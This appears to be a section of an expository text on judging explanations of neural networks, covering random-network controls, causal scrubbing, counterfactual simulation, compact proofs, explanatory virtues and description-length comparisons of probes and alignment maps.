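*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results about neural networks. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier, can look convincing even when the classifier's weights are replaced with random numbers. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find seemingly meaningful features in random transformers, and have found several incompatible circuits in small random networks. Untrained networks also did well in many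 of the experiments on alignment maps, gradient descent and belief states.

The remedy is to use random networks as a control. Researchers choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network. They then repeat the whole analysis on B networks with the same architecture but random weights, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

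A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or 0.048, if the trained network beats them all, and 2/21, or 0.095, if just one of them equals it. Twenty networks are therefore barely enough to meet the usual 5 per cent standard.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They averaged each layer's activations over a sentence from a film review and trained a linear probe to tell whether the sentence was positive. Probes on every layer clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 randomised copies of BERT. The gap did grow in the later layers. A random network mixes up the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can presumably still detect words like "awful".

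Some correspondences pass this control. When the researchers probed for parts of speech, BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. They also looked for the latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160M. This time they randomised the layers but kept the trained vectors for individual words, to test what the layers add to those vectors. The trained model's advantage became clear by the final layers.

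A false correspondence can pass by chance if it is tested on many layers, the same problem as in the salmon study. If someone tested each of the 12 layers of an untrained copy of BERT against 20 other untrained copies, and the layers were independent, at least one layer would beat all 20 about 44 per cent of the time. A false correspondence can also pass because training taught the network something related, which is why Jerpelea needed a control model trained on similar text. Beating random networks shows only that training affects the score, and Méloux and colleagues call it "a very low bar".

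The test at least takes little compute, since random networks need no training. The largest model in these experiments had 160 million parameters, and Sutter and colleagues ran similar controls on one with 410 million.

### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues' larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first specify three things. They choose a collection of questions, μ, with a weight for each. They decide which explanations to consider, E. And they choose a measure, D, of how wrong an answer is. The questions can be about interventions, such as what the network would output if someone held a certain unit at 0. The error of an explanation e is then

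L(e) = average over questions q in μ of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e gives to q).

The best explanation in E is the one with the lowest error. If several incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error, the task isn't identifiable, and no amount of data will single one out.

In the pairs network with its spare units, the choice of μ determines whether the three-gate circuit and its rival have different errors. Let D be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If μ contains only ordinary runs on 0s and 1s, both have an error of 0, so the task isn't identifiable. If half the questions are instead about interchange interventions, the three-gate circuit still makes no mistakes, but the rival gets half of those questions wrong, so its error is 0.25.

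Méloux and colleagues think that most common interpretability tasks aren't identifiable and that this is the underlying cause of the false discoveries. They want researchers to report how uncertain an explanation is, as researchers do with confidence intervals in clinical trials. On their view, people with different purposes can reasonably choose different questions, but once they have fixed μ, E and D, the network determines which explanation is best.

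They call the framework tentative. I think it is useful mainly because researchers who use it have to write down which questions an explanation is supposed to answer. It doesn't help them choose those questions, and an explanation with an error of 0 may still fail on a question outside μ.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a value that should matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) takes the opposite approach. Researchers make as many changes as they can that *shouldn't* matter if the match is right, then measure how much of the network's performance survives:

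1. State which parts of the network stand for which variables of the algorithm. All other parts count as irrelevant.
2. Pick an input and work backwards from the output.
3. Replace each part that stands for a variable with its activation on another input, chosen at random from those that give the variable the same value. Do the same for the parts that feed into it.
4. Replace the irrelevant parts with their activations on a random input.
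5. Repeat many times and average the loss.

The share of performance recovered is

(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original),

where L_shuffled is the loss when someone shuffles the correct answers among the inputs.

When the pairs network gets the input (1,1,0,1), the first pair matches, so we can replace the values of the units for p with those from any input whose first pair matches, such as (0,0,1,0). The second pair doesn't match, so we can replace the values of the units for q with those from another input whose second pair doesn't match, such as (1,1,1,0). Then p is still 0, q is still 1, and the network still answers "different". With 0s and 1s, these replacements never change the answer, so the three gates recover all of the performance. On the rival account, the units for p and q are irrelevant, so we can fill them with values from a random input. The network is then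 right half the time, which is chance, so the rival account recovers none of the performance.

Redwood's researchers first applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. They thought that two of its attention heads, the separate components of an attention layer, check that a sequence starts with an opening bracket and has as many closing brackets as opening ones, and that a third head checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. The hypothesis recovered 88 per cent of performance when they also specified how the first two heads get their information, 84 per cent when they specified this for the third head instead, and 72 per cent when they did both. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

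They also studied how a two-layer language model continues repeated phrases. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier and the text now ends in "Marie", the model tends to predict "Curie". The simplest account is that a head in the first layer labels each word with the word before it, and a head in the second layer finds a word labelled "Marie". This account recovered only 35 per cent of performance. The researchers raised the figure to 86 per cent by revising the account so that the second head could compare three consecutive tokens and use more information from the first layer.

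It isn't obvious whether 86 per cent is good. One of the developers later said it had been a mistake to think they knew how to interpret these scores, and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

A wrong hypothesis can even get a perfect score, because the test measures average performance. Suppose the objects in the pairs network can also be 2s, so the network gets only 65 of the 81 inputs right. Scrubbing replaces the distance within each mismatched pair with a random one. This corrects some of the network's mistakes and introduces others, but the average accuracy is still exactly 65/81. The three gates therefore recover 100 per cent of performance, although they give the wrong prediction for 16 of the 81 inputs.

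Redwood Research also points out that if two features always occur together in the data, the test can't distinguish a part that detects one from a part that detects the other. It adds that some networks contain parts that suppress a useful rule in cases where it wouldn't apply. If a hypothesis leaves these parts out, scrambling them may improve performance and make the hypothesis look more complete than it is.

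The method is hard to scale. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, and the full bracket hypothesis already combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. The developers also tried the method on the name-prediction task, and one of them called the results mediocre. They gave up interpretability research a few months after the project, partly because explanations scored so badly. The later uses they list involve toy or very small models. In one of these, published results on modular arithmetic held up well, but a dispute over the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms still followed.

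### Will the model get this one right?

Causal scrubbing can use only inputs from the dataset researchers supply. If a correspondence describes how a network works, it should also help people predict what the network does with other inputs.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. To judge whether a price lies between two limits, the proposed algorithm checks whether it is above the lower one and whether it is below the upper one. After using linear maps to find where the model stores the results of these checks, the researchers predicted whether it would answer a new question correctly:

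1. Run the model on the new question and record the activations that stand for one of the algorithm's variables.
2. Insert them into runs on several familiar questions.
3. Count how often the model then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts for the combination.
4. The higher the count, the more likely the model is to have answered the new question correctly.

One test is called counterfactual simulation. It relies on the idea that if a model still computes the variable in its usual way, it is probably still solving the task.

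They compared it with the model's own confidence in its answer and with a probe they trained on the last token of the prompt to predict correctness. Each score is the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher rating than one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The probe did best on familiar price questions, scoring 0.955 against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation and 0.804 for confidence. The ranking changed when the researchers switched the currency. The table shows this case and three others.

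| Task | Change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices | Different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Predicting a name | Names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | Different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exams | Distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

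Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes tested, but a version that used only the first few tokens of the model's reply scored just 0.624 on the currency change.

This is better evidence than a high interchange intervention accuracy on the original questions. The two were usually correlated, but some activations in early layers had near-perfect interchange accuracy and still predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not it answers correctly.

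A nearly empty explanation can also pass the test. The exam questions cover subjects from law to abstract algebra, but the proposed algorithm captures little more than their multiple-choice format, so it doesn't explain how the model does algebra. It still gave the best predictions when the researchers added distracting text, although on ordinary questions it did slightly worse than confidence (0.785 compared with 0.810).

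### Predicting without looking inside

Researchers can even predict a model's behaviour fairly well without any account of its internals. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had AI agents search for odd behaviour in a model's responses and test what caused it by editing the prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range of random numbers produced by a piece of code as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When an agent renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

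The researchers then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to read a conversation and judge whether a given edit would change the behaviour. On 1,294 of these questions about Gemma, it scored 0.814 on the scale that Huang and colleagues use. They also gave it three tools that describe Gemma's activations in words or as lists of features, but its scores with them were slightly lower, at 0.808, 0.810 and 0.812. Two other predictors, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't benefit from the tools either, and one tool reduced Gemini's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

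The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit targeted and the odd behaviour, but both were mostly visible in the conversation anyway. In the 479 cases where the feature caused the behaviour, the output of the tool that the researchers analysed most closely stated this causal link only 3 times.

These results don't contradict Huang and colleagues, because the tools describe activations rather than match the model to an algorithm, and Opus wasn't allowed to make the interventions on Gemma that counterfactual simulation requires. But the comparison shows why a good prediction score means little until we know how well someone could predict without the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only "suggestive evidence". Their study also shows that prediction tests can be run on much larger models than those used for causal scrubbing.

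### Turning an explanation into a proof

Predictions are tested on a sample of inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Suppose again that the objects in the pairs network can be 0, 1 or 2. Running the network on all 81 possible inputs proves that it gets 65 of them right.

A shorter proof uses the distances p and q. We work out p for the nine possible first pairs and q for the nine second pairs, then check the output for the nine combinations of p and q. This takes 27 checks instead of 81 and still gives exactly 65 out of 81, or about 80 per cent.

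If we use only the three gates, we record whether each distance is 0 and ignore its size. That leaves four combinations, for a total of 22 checks. But when both distances are above 0, we can't tell whether the output is 0, so we have to count all 36 of these inputs as errors. The proof then guarantees only 45 correct answers, or 56 per cent.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose grading explanations by the trade-off between the length of a proof and the minimum accuracy it guarantees. A good explanation should give a short proof of a high minimum accuracy. Running the network on every input always gives a perfect bound, but this works equally well on a network that nobody understands, because it lists the outputs without explaining them.

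Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of 1, and copies the numbers it attends to. The researchers proved that a network that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on many others, so they didn't have to check each of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Their shortest proofs also used the rest of the explanation of how the networks work.

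| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation treats some parts of the network as noise, and a proof has to allow for the largest error that noise could cause. These allowances multiply, so when the researchers approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

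In one group of proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be higher for networks that the explanation described more accurately. The relationship was moderate (R² = 0.41).

A valid proof can't guarantee an accuracy that the network lacks, but it can make an explanation seem better supported than it is. Someone could attach any explanation to a proof that runs the network on every input, so a bound supports an explanation only if the explanation made the proof shorter. A low bound doesn't refute an explanation, as the proofs for group networks showed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that an explanation generally has to be causal and mechanistic to give a useful bound. A match between outputs alone doesn't shorten the proof, because the only way to confirm it is to run the inputs.

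Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for one simple kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a more automatic method. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. Because this description is imperfect, the proof has to track its error from layer to layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error,

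where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound on the error reaches 6.3 after only six layers.

In practice, the bounds for single layers were informative, but the errors were too large for the method to guarantee anything about a whole model, even one with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. As of June 2026, the method wasn't practical for large models.

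### Where one can rely on a match

For a fixed set of inputs, a compact proof gives the firmest support because it covers all of them. The bounds that Gross and colleagues proved cover every list of four numbers from 0 to 63, but not lists of five. Causal scrubbing supports a claim about average performance on a dataset, which can be high despite failures on the rare inputs that may matter most.

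Researchers have to try similar inputs to find out whether a match extends to them. Counterfactual simulation worked almost perfectly when the names were in a different language. When Huang and colleagues rephrased an instruction-following task, counterfactual simulation scored 0.772, only slightly above the 0.739 for confidence.

All these tests examine a network whose weights are fixed, so a correspondence that passes may no longer pass after further training. Suppose more training changes a single weight in the pairs network, so that one unit computes 0.9x1 − x2 instead of x1 − x2. On (1,0,0,1) and (1,0,1,0), p is now 0.9 and q is 1, so the network outputs 0.1, which means "different" and is wrong in both cases. Accuracy on inputs of 0s and 1s falls from 100 to 87.5 per cent.

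Researchers need to repeat the tests whenever the weights change. Compact proofs make this easier because the mathematical argument holds for any weights in the same architecture, so only the calculation has to be redone. Gross and colleagues reused their arguments this way for all 151 of their networks, which were trained separately rather than taken from different stages of one training run.

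## What makes one explanation of a network better than another?

Two explanations of the same network can both pass testing. One team explained card-shuffling networks with matrices and another explained them with cosets, and researchers had no agreed way to choose between the two explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from this case in *Evaluating Explanations*. They collect the properties that philosophers of science recommend for choosing between theories and define each one for neural networks.

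### Explanatory virtues

They call these properties explanatory virtues and draw on four traditions. Bayesians judge an explanation by the probabilities it gives to observations. Thomas Kuhn listed five values that scientists use to compare theories. David Deutsch, building on Karl Popper, asks how easily someone could alter an explanation to save it. The nomological tradition, which goes back to Hempel and Oppenheim, values general laws.

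| Tradition | Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Accuracy | The explanation gives a high probability to the data it was meant to explain |
| Bayesian | Precision | It makes narrow predictions |
| Bayesian | Prior | It was already probable given background knowledge |
| Bayesian | Descriptiveness | It fits each observation separately |
| Bayesian | Co-explanation | It fits the observations together better than it fits them separately |
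| Bayesian | Power and unification | The same two virtues, for predictions instead of data |
| Kuhnian | Consistency | It contains no contradictions |
| Kuhnian | Simplicity | It has few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates it |
| Kuhnian | Fruitfulness | It gives a high probability to data that nobody had when they proposed it |
| Deutschian | Falsifiability | It makes predictions that could turn out wrong |
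| Deutschian | Being hard to vary | Small changes make it worse |
| Nomological | Lawfulness | It appeals to general laws or principles |

Kuhn's list also includes accuracy and unification.

Co-explanation is the least familiar of these. Suppose we know only that the pairs network gives the same answer to two particular inputs, but not which answer. This doesn't help us predict the answer to either input alone. But it gives a joint probability of 1/2 to the two answers we observe, while independent guesses would give them 1/4. The co-explanation is the logarithm of the ratio, log₂ 2, or one bit.

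Deutsch uses the seasons to illustrate what makes an explanation hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad whenever her daughter visits Hades. Replacing any of the characters would leave the predictions the same. In the scientific explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit increases its log accuracy minus its complexity. This seems too weak, since replacing one god with another changes neither quantity. The definition works better if every small edit has to lower this difference. The map that makes any algorithm match a network would then fail, because it is a table of the algorithm's answers that one could rewrite for a different algorithm.

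An explanation can have many virtues and still be a poor one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a list of every calculation a network performs on an input. The list is accurate, precise and falsifiable, and it describes causes. But it is extremely long, treats each input separately and predicts nothing new. They think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most when choosing between explanations.

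They also rate four methods by how well each takes the virtues into account. Clustering similar activations does poorly because it doesn't trace causes. Sparse autoencoders do somewhat better, but researchers can keep adding features without much justification. Causal abstraction does well on causes and falsifiability but poorly on unification, since researchers usually study one circuit at a time and give no credit for parts that explain several tasks. None of these three methods involves a search for general laws.

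Compact proofs get the highest ratings because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. But the comparison is a little unfair, because compact proofs are a way to evaluate explanations that someone has already found, while the other methods also produce explanations. The ratings are also the judgement of two people, one of whom, Jaburi, has worked on compact proofs.

### Do the virtues track truth?

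Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that explanations with these virtues are more likely to be true. This is plausible for fruitfulness, since a false explanation would need luck to predict new data, but the case for simplicity is weaker.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) examines a similar claim about training. Large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, and many researchers explain this by saying that training favours simple models. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the theorems linking simplicity to success on new data are about whole classes of models. A class is simple in this sense if its members can't fit every possible pattern of data, however complicated the individual members are.

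For example, suppose a researcher writes down 1,000 alignment maps in advance and scores each on the same 10,000 randomly chosen swaps. By a standard inequality, the chance that any score is more than 3 percentage points from that map's long-run score is at most about 1 in 33,000. This holds even if every map is very complicated, because the bound depends on the number of maps and not on their complexity.

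The simplicity of a single model is also hard to define, because the length of its description depends on the language. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the curves sin αx, which have one adjustable number, α. We can place any number of points on a line so that, whatever yes-or-no labels they get, some value of α reproduces those labels. Counting adjustable numbers would make this class look very simple, although it can fit almost anything.

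Settling on a small class of maps, such as rotations, before running the tests is statistically sound because it makes a high score likely to carry over to similar swaps. But a score that carries over doesn't show that the network works as the algorithm does. With parasite features, the score carries over even though the network works differently.

### What a map costs in bits

One way to make simplicity precise is to measure an explanation by the length of the message it lets us send. Suppose we swap activations in a network 10,000 times and want to send someone its yes-or-no answers, half of which are yes. Without an explanation, this takes one bit per answer, or 10,000 bits. If an algorithm and an alignment map predict 99 per cent of the answers, we only have to send corrections, which cost

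−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.081 bits

per answer, or about 808 bits in total. The explanation saves about 9,190 bits, but we also have to send the map.

A rotation in 16 dimensions has 16 × 15/2 = 120 free parameters. At 16 bits each, specifying it takes 1,920 bits, far fewer than it saves. A non-linear map with 5,000 parameters takes 80,000 bits, which is more than it saves. The table shows the net saving for each map if both predict 99 per cent of the answers.

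| Map | Cost | Net saving, 10,000 answers | Net saving, 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1,920 bits | 7,270 bits | 90,000 bits |
| Non-linear | 80,000 bits | −70,810 bits | 11,920 bits |

With 100,000 answers, the non-linear map also saves more bits than are needed to describe it. The rotation is still better, but only because we assumed that it predicts equally well. If it predicted 90 per cent of the answers, the non-linear map would overtake it at about 201,000 answers. Researchers can run as many swaps as their computing power allows, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* trained some of its maps on 1.28 million. With that many answers, a map with 99 per cent accuracy could have over 70,000 parameters and still save more bits than are needed to describe it.

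The result also depends on the code. At 8 bits per parameter, the non-linear map breaks even at about 43,500 answers instead of 87,000. If we swap only one coordinate, we need to specify only one direction rather than the whole rotation, which takes 15 numbers, or 240 bits at 16 bits each. The more general linear maps that can create parasite features need 30 numbers, or 480 bits, and the extra 240 bits are too small a penalty to discourage their use. But in a layer with 4,096 units, even one direction takes 65,520 bits, so under this code we would reject the simplest linear map if we had only 10,000 answers.

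Each map defines its own swaps, so two maps don't predict exactly the same set of answers. This makes description length harder to apply to maps than to probes, where the labels are the same for every probe.

### The debate about probes

Researchers faced the same choice between simple and flexible tools when they began training probes to read grammar from language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a meaningless control task, and called the difference selectivity. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising it.

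A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task, which tested grammar, and 71.2 per cent on the control task, which tested memorisation. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so it was only 0.1 points better at grammar but far better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control score to 80.6 per cent and barely changed its score on the real task.

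Researchers still use such controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did worse than with the real labels. The search for a carry worth 7 in an addition model was a similar control for alignment maps.

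Control tasks can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe that was the most selective by another test looked the least selective on a control task, where it scored 74.5 per cent. The paper questioned the assumption that a model's activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. Each label depends only on the word, which the activations usually identify.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite approach, which is to always use the most accurate probe, however complex. If the aim is to measure how much information activations contain about grammar, every probe gives an underimate, and the most accurate probe comes closest. But they also pointed out that BERT almost certainly gives different activations to different sentences, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them.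 The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers need a definition of how *easy* information is to extract. Pimentel later co-wrote the theorem that almost any algorithm can match almost any network, which also depends on different inputs having different activations.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered such a definition. They measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. They considered charging a fixed number of bits per parameter, as we did for the rotation, but called this "highly inefficient" for neural networks. One of their alternatives avoids sending the probe at all:

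1. Send the first small block of labels without a probe.
2. Let the sender and the receiver each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use that probe to compress the next block, then repeat with more data.

If a property is easy to read from the activations, the probe learns it from a few examples and the labels can be sent in a short message. On ELMo's lowest layer, a flexible probe was less accurate on real parts of speech (93.7 per cent) than on random labels (96.3 per cent), but the real labels took 173,000 bits to send and the random ones 302,000. The real labels took fewer bits in all ten versions of the probe that Voita and Titov tried, while accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight.

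Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. A probe for parts of speech on ELMo's first layer above the word vectors was 97.8 per cent accurate, compared with 95.7 per cent when the layers had random weights. The description length was 192,000 bits for the trained network and 294,000 bits for the random one.

One could score alignment maps in much the same way, by how few swaps they need before they predict well. This would favour maps that use structure already present in the network over maps that have to learn the algorithm themselves. But the score would only measure how easy a match is to find, and parasite features can be easy to find too.

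### Different purposes, different maps

A short description of a network may still be hard for a person to understand. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) therefore judge an explanation by both the number of bits needed to describe the network's components and their connections, and the difficulty of relating those components to ideas that people already have. Rewriting a network more compactly improves the explanation only if it reduces the description length by at least as much as it increases this difficulty. Researchers can calculate the description length once they choose a code. They have studied the difficulty much less, and Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the reader's goals and knowledge.

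The goal also determines what a map has to preserve. Suppose someone asks why the pairs network answered "different" to (1,1,0,1). A good answer is that the first pair matches and the second doesn't. The map behind this answer only has to be right about that input and the alternatives the person has in mind, such as (1,1,0,0). Someone who wants to know how the network does the task in general needs a map that holds for all its inputs and for swaps between them.

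Someone who plans to train the network further needs to predict the errors that a small weight change causes. For the pairs network, we can do this from the equation for its output, |p − q|, but not from the three gates. The equation is the better formal object for this purpose, although it is less tidy.

Williams and colleagues conclude that no single way to divide a network into parts is the true one. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one. Similarly, controlling a model's outputs, understanding how it generalises and detecting deception may each require a different division.

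### Lessons from models of vision

Neuroscientists have a similar debate in which the network is the model and the brain is the thing to explain. Networks trained to recognise objects predict the responses of neurons in the visual system remarkably well, and researchers disagree about whether this explains vision. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, think the question is badly posed. They recommend settling five things first:

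1. what counts as an explanation
2. which aspect of vision it should explain
3. which features of the model are supposed to match the brain
4. how much of the explanation the model provides
5. how much of it people have to understand, and which people.

The third question often causes trouble. Nobody thinks the brain has as many neurons as the model has units, but many researchers think the model's successive layers correspond to successive brain areas. Colaço and colleagues cite an experiment that counts against this. When researchers fed brain activity into a network, even activity from early visual areas supported object recognition only if they fed it into a late layer. Other claims about the model could still be true.

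On the fifth question, they distinguish understanding a model from understanding how it maps onto its target. This distinction is useful for alignment maps. Three XNOR gates are easy to understand, but if a 5,000-parameter map connects them to the network, the part nobody understands is now in the map instead of the network.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that we don't always need to understand how a model works to learn from it. She thinks the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it models. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can contribute to our understanding even if we don't understand well how it works, because doctors have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer.

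Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, is less optimistic. To understand why something happens, a person must have a largely correct explanation, accept it with good reason, and be able to draw conclusions from it, including about slightly different cases. A weather network might contain such an explanation, but people who only use its forecasts typically don't know whether it does. Beisbart agrees that scientists can use networks to discover facts that help them explain the weather.

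In a formal correspondence, the algorithm is usually easy to understand, so nearly all the doubt is about its link to the network. A person who knows the three gates can work out what would happen if one changed, which is the ability Beisbart asks for. But if the only evidence for the gates is a score from an unrestricted map, that person has no good reason to think the conclusions apply to the network.

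### Is a good explanation just one that suits its audience?

If the best explanation depends on people's purposes and what they can understand, one might worry that the choice is a matter of taste, because a researcher could defend any favourite account by choosing questions it answers well.

Méloux and colleagues reply that although people choose the questions, the network determines the answers. A patient and a surgeon may want different explanations of the same heart failure, but whether a valve leaks doesn't depend on what either of them wants. They concede that researchers can still choose questions that favour a particular account, though others can then object to the choice. But asking fewer questions can't make an account the only correct one, because any rival that answered all the original questions perfectly also answers the remaining ones, and more rivals may now do so too.

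They also accept that people can follow only a handful of interacting parts at once, so an explanation can be correct but useless to its readers. This part of the objection seems right. The number of parts a reader can follow affects which explanations are worth writing down, but not how the network responds to interventions.

Even with a fixed purpose and audience, the virtues may not determine which explanation is better. Suppose a network computes p in two identical groups of units, and either group is enough to produce the right answer. An explanation that uses the first group is exactly as simple as one that uses the second. Méloux and colleagues recommend asking more questions in such cases, such as what happens when someone disables one group or both. The answers would show that the network has a backup, which neither single-group explanation includes.
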